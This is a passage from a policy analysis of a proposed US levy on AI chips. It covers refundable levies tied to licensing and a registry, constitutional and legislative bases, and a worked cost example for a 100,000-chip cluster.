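The potential revenue is large. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, mostly free of the 25 percent chip duty because of its exemption for American data centers. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have raised about $36 billion. The import category probably includes processors that a levy on AI chips would not cover.

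A levy on purchases of computing time would be easier to avoid than a levy on chips. Faivre and Cen warn that large companies could build their own data centers and stop buying computing time. A chip levy applies whether a company rents out its chips or uses them itself.

Collecting the levy at the first sale or import, regardless of where the chip goes next, would also help it avoid conflict with the constitutional ban on export taxes, as it did for the ozone tax. The current duty is charged when chips are imported, before they are re-exported, which Reason (2026) calls an apparent constitutional workaround.

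### Whether licensed users pay less

The 1921 grain tax exempted trades on approved exchanges. A chip levy built the same way would charge the full rate for chips at unlicensed sites and little or nothing for chips at licensed ones.

With a 25 percent levy, a $40,000 chip would cost an unlicensed company $50,000, while a licensed company exempt from the levy would still pay $40,000. If only the largest companies could afford to qualify for a license, they would gain an advantage much like the one approved grain exchanges expected. Making the license available to any competent operator, including universities and small cloud companies, would reduce that advantage.

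Exempting licensed users would also remove most of the revenue, since the largest data centers would be the first to seek licenses. The government would then lose money by granting a license, whereas under the export payments it loses money by refusing one. An agency that depended on the levy for its budget would therefore have a reason to license slowly. Congress could avoid this by paying for inspectors from general revenue.

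### Whether the rate rises over time

Inflation eroded the $200 firearms tax, but a chip levy would weaken mainly because chips improve quickly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes "impressive" growth in the speed and memory of Nvidia's data center chips.

Suppose that new chips double in speed every two years while the price stays at $40,000. A flat levy of $10,000 per chip would then fall by half per unit of computing in two years, and by three-quarters in four. A 25 percent levy would do the same, because the price has not changed. To keep the levy per unit of computing constant, Congress could charge by performance, perhaps using the measure already in the export rules. The ozone law did something similar by using the same damage weights for the tax and the quota. But a performance-based levy that started at $10,000 per chip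 would reach $40,000 on a new chip after four years, equal to the chip's price.

The levy's rate should depend on its purpose. A levy meant to limit total computing would have to rise with chip performance, while one meant only to keep chips on a registry needs to be high enough that owners want their refund. Casar's bill links its rates to unemployment, which suits a tax meant to pay for jobs but would make little sense for either of these purposes.

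### Chips inside imported servers

If a levy covered loose chips but not finished servers, companies would import servers instead. Congress closed the same gap in the ozone tax by also taxing imported products made with CFCs. Servers would be easier to tax than those products, because an importer can list the AI chips in each machine by model and serial number.

In August the administration was preparing tariffs that could cover servers, laptops and game consoles, with possible exemptions for companies investing in American chipmaking (Free Press Journal, *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*). According to Stan (2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*), a review that could end the data center exemption was due on July 1 but had not appeared by late August.

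Congress should levy only the AI chips in a product, not everything that contains a semiconductor. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) warns that tariffs on products containing chips would cost the economy much more than tariffs on the chips themselves, since a modern car alone has 1,000 to 3,000 chips.

A levy on chips or servers would not reach computing that an American company rents abroad. The ozone tax covered solvent that foreign factories had used up in making imported goods, but a similar tax on the computing used to develop a model would need reliable figures from foreign data centers, and the model can enter the country over the internet.

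### Who keeps the registry

The firearms registry is the closest precedent for tracking individual items, and CFC smuggling showed the danger of splitting records between agencies. A chip registry should therefore match every customs entry to a registered owner and location, whichever agency runs it.

BIS already licenses chip exports and has the technical staff. The IRS would be an awkward choice because the law limits its sharing of tax information. Congress may soon require some tracking of exported chips. In *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), Sen. Banks's office reported in July that the Senate's annual defense bill was expected to include the Chip Security Act, which concerns location checks on those chips. A domestic registry would cover far more chips.

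Existing chip owners would be easier to register than existing firearm owners were, because companies own nearly all large clusters and the Supreme Court has long held that corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. Congress could give owners a few months to register without penalty. Owners would also need a way to remove failed chips from the registry and restore lost records, which owners of registered firearms lack.

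### Which power the statute names

After the 2026 ruling against the silencer registry, a chip registry that rested only on a tax would be at risk if a later Congress cut the levy to zero. The bills so far differ in their legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce." LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on July 23 and in committee. Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* amends the tax code to impose an excise on "systemically important AI activity."

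The safer design would base the license and registry on the commerce power, with a finding about interstate trade like the one Congress made for grain futures in 1922, and put the levy in the tax code. The ozone quota and tax were separate in the same way.

Faivre and Cen consider it an advantage that Congress can pass tax laws through budget reconciliation. But a licensing rule would probably fail the Byrd rule, as a provision ending the firearms registry did, so a simple majority might be able to pass the levy but not the license. A levy that gave refunds for licensed chips would therefore be incomplete until Congress passed a separate licensing law. A simple majority could also repeal the levy later through reconciliation.

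### A worked example

An illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips at $40,000 each would cost $4 billion. The price and the four-year chip life are round assumptions, and the total leaves out buildings, networking and staff.

A three-month training run uses one-sixteenth of the chips' life, so it accounts for $250 million of their cost. A 25 percent levy adds $1 billion to the cost of the cluster and $62.5 million to the cost of the run. At $30,000 a chip, all these dollar amounts would be a quarter lower.

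Salinas's electricity tax would add much less. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would use about 307 million kilowatt-hours, and the tax would be about $3 million. That would hardly deter a company willing to spend $250 million on chips for one run. The company might also pay the $62.5 million if it expected the model to earn billions.

Now suppose Congress sets the levy at 100 percent and refunds it while each chip stays registered at a licensed site. If the chips vanished on the first day, the company would lose the $4 billion levy as well as the chips. The government could collect the levy at purchase and repay a sixteenth every three months, or it could collect only if a chip went missing and require the company to post a bond, as match manufacturers had to in 1912. The table uses a financing cost of 8 percent a year and a bond fee of 1 percent of the amount covered.

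| | 25% levy, no refund | 100% levy, repaid over four years | 100% levy, owed only if chips go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at purchase | $1 billion | $4 billion | Bond fee only |
| Average cost per three-month run | $62.5 million | $42.5 million in interest | $10 million in bond fees |
| Extra loss if every chip vanishes on day one | None | $4 billion | $4 billion |

The repaid levy costs less per run than the 25 percent levy, but the company must raise $4 billion in advance, which would be hard for small firms. The amount it stands to lose also falls with each repayment, to $2 billion after two years. The bond keeps the full amount at stake for less money, if an insurer will cover it.

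The refund also makes diversion less profitable. Suppose a foreign buyer who cannot get an export license offers $65,000 for a chip. Under the 25 percent levy, the company would pay $50,000 for a replacement and still gain $15,000. Under the refundable levy, a replacement would cost $40,000 after the expected refund, but the company would forfeit the $40,000 levy on the old chip and so lose $15,000. An offer above $80,000 would make the sale profitable again, though fear of prosecution might still deter the seller.

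The 25 percent levy is better at raising money. Nextgov reports that the June draft would give CAISI $100 million a year, so the levy on this one cluster would fund CAISI for ten years at that level. A refundable levy that worked would raise almost nothing, which is a weakness if the taxing power is its only legal basis.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). At that rate, the fine would take 200 days to reach $4 billion. But the fine applies to the dangerous conduct, whereas a company that ignored the order would keep its refund if its chips stayed at the licensed site.

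Congress could withdraw the refund for any breach of the license, but a $4 billion charge for one late report would resemble the child labor tax, which did not vary with the size of the offense. Congress could avoid that problem by tying the refund only to each chip's location and punishing other breaches separately.

### Where the analogy strains

The same type of chip can train a frontier system, forecast the weather or search for drugs, and a levy charges for all of these uses. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal noted that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, so a carbon tax can charge each in proportion. With frontier AI, the danger may come mostly from a single run, by the first company to train a new generation of model. A levy spread evenly over every chip charges harmless users too much and that run too little.

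Chips also last for years, so a levy on new ones would leave a large untaxed stock. The ozone law's yearly tax on inventories covered only part of the existing stock of ozone-depleting chemicals. But chips become outdated far sooner than machine guns wear out. If chips stay useful for four years, a registry that started with new purchases would cover most useful chips by about 2031, even if existing owners never registered.

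Better algorithms may weaken the controls faster than old hardware does. If developers could train the worked example's model with a third of the computing, the run would use about $83 million of chip life and carry a levy of about $21 million. It could also fall below the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million. The 10^26-operation line in the Risk Evaluation Act has the same weakness, and Congress would have to approve any change to it. Faivre and Cen call such size thresholds brittle because firms can restructure around them. A levy has no such cutoff, but it still shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

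This is also a problem for anyone hoping to slow AI by limiting chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a cap on computing power would limit how much developers could use for AI at any time, but warns that a crude quota has several drawbacks. One is clear from a comparison with CFCs, where the quantity under quota corresponded directly to damage to the ozone layer. A quota on chips would fix the number of machines while the capability each could produce kept rising.

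Training can also move abroad. The ozone treaty worked partly because most countries adopted it, and EPA had expected American cuts alone to achieve much less. No comparable agreement covers frontier training. The United States has some influence over foreign data centers because it controls exports of American-designed chips, but a company could still train on chips already abroad or on another country's chips. The Tax Policy Center notes that export taxes similarly encourage firms to make and sell goods that escape the tax.

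The main difference is that a license covers how chips are used, while a levy covers the chips themselves. Under the Harrison Act, a druggist's registration and his records concerned the same sales of the same drugs. A chip registry can show that 100,000 chips are in a building in Ohio, but not whether the chips are serving customers or training a model that the government has refused to approve. To find out, inspectors would need logs of how the chips were used, like those Sammet and Wale proposed, or the access to data centers that the Ban Superintelligence Act would give the new department. They could use the registry to learn which buildings to visit and how much computing each one could do.
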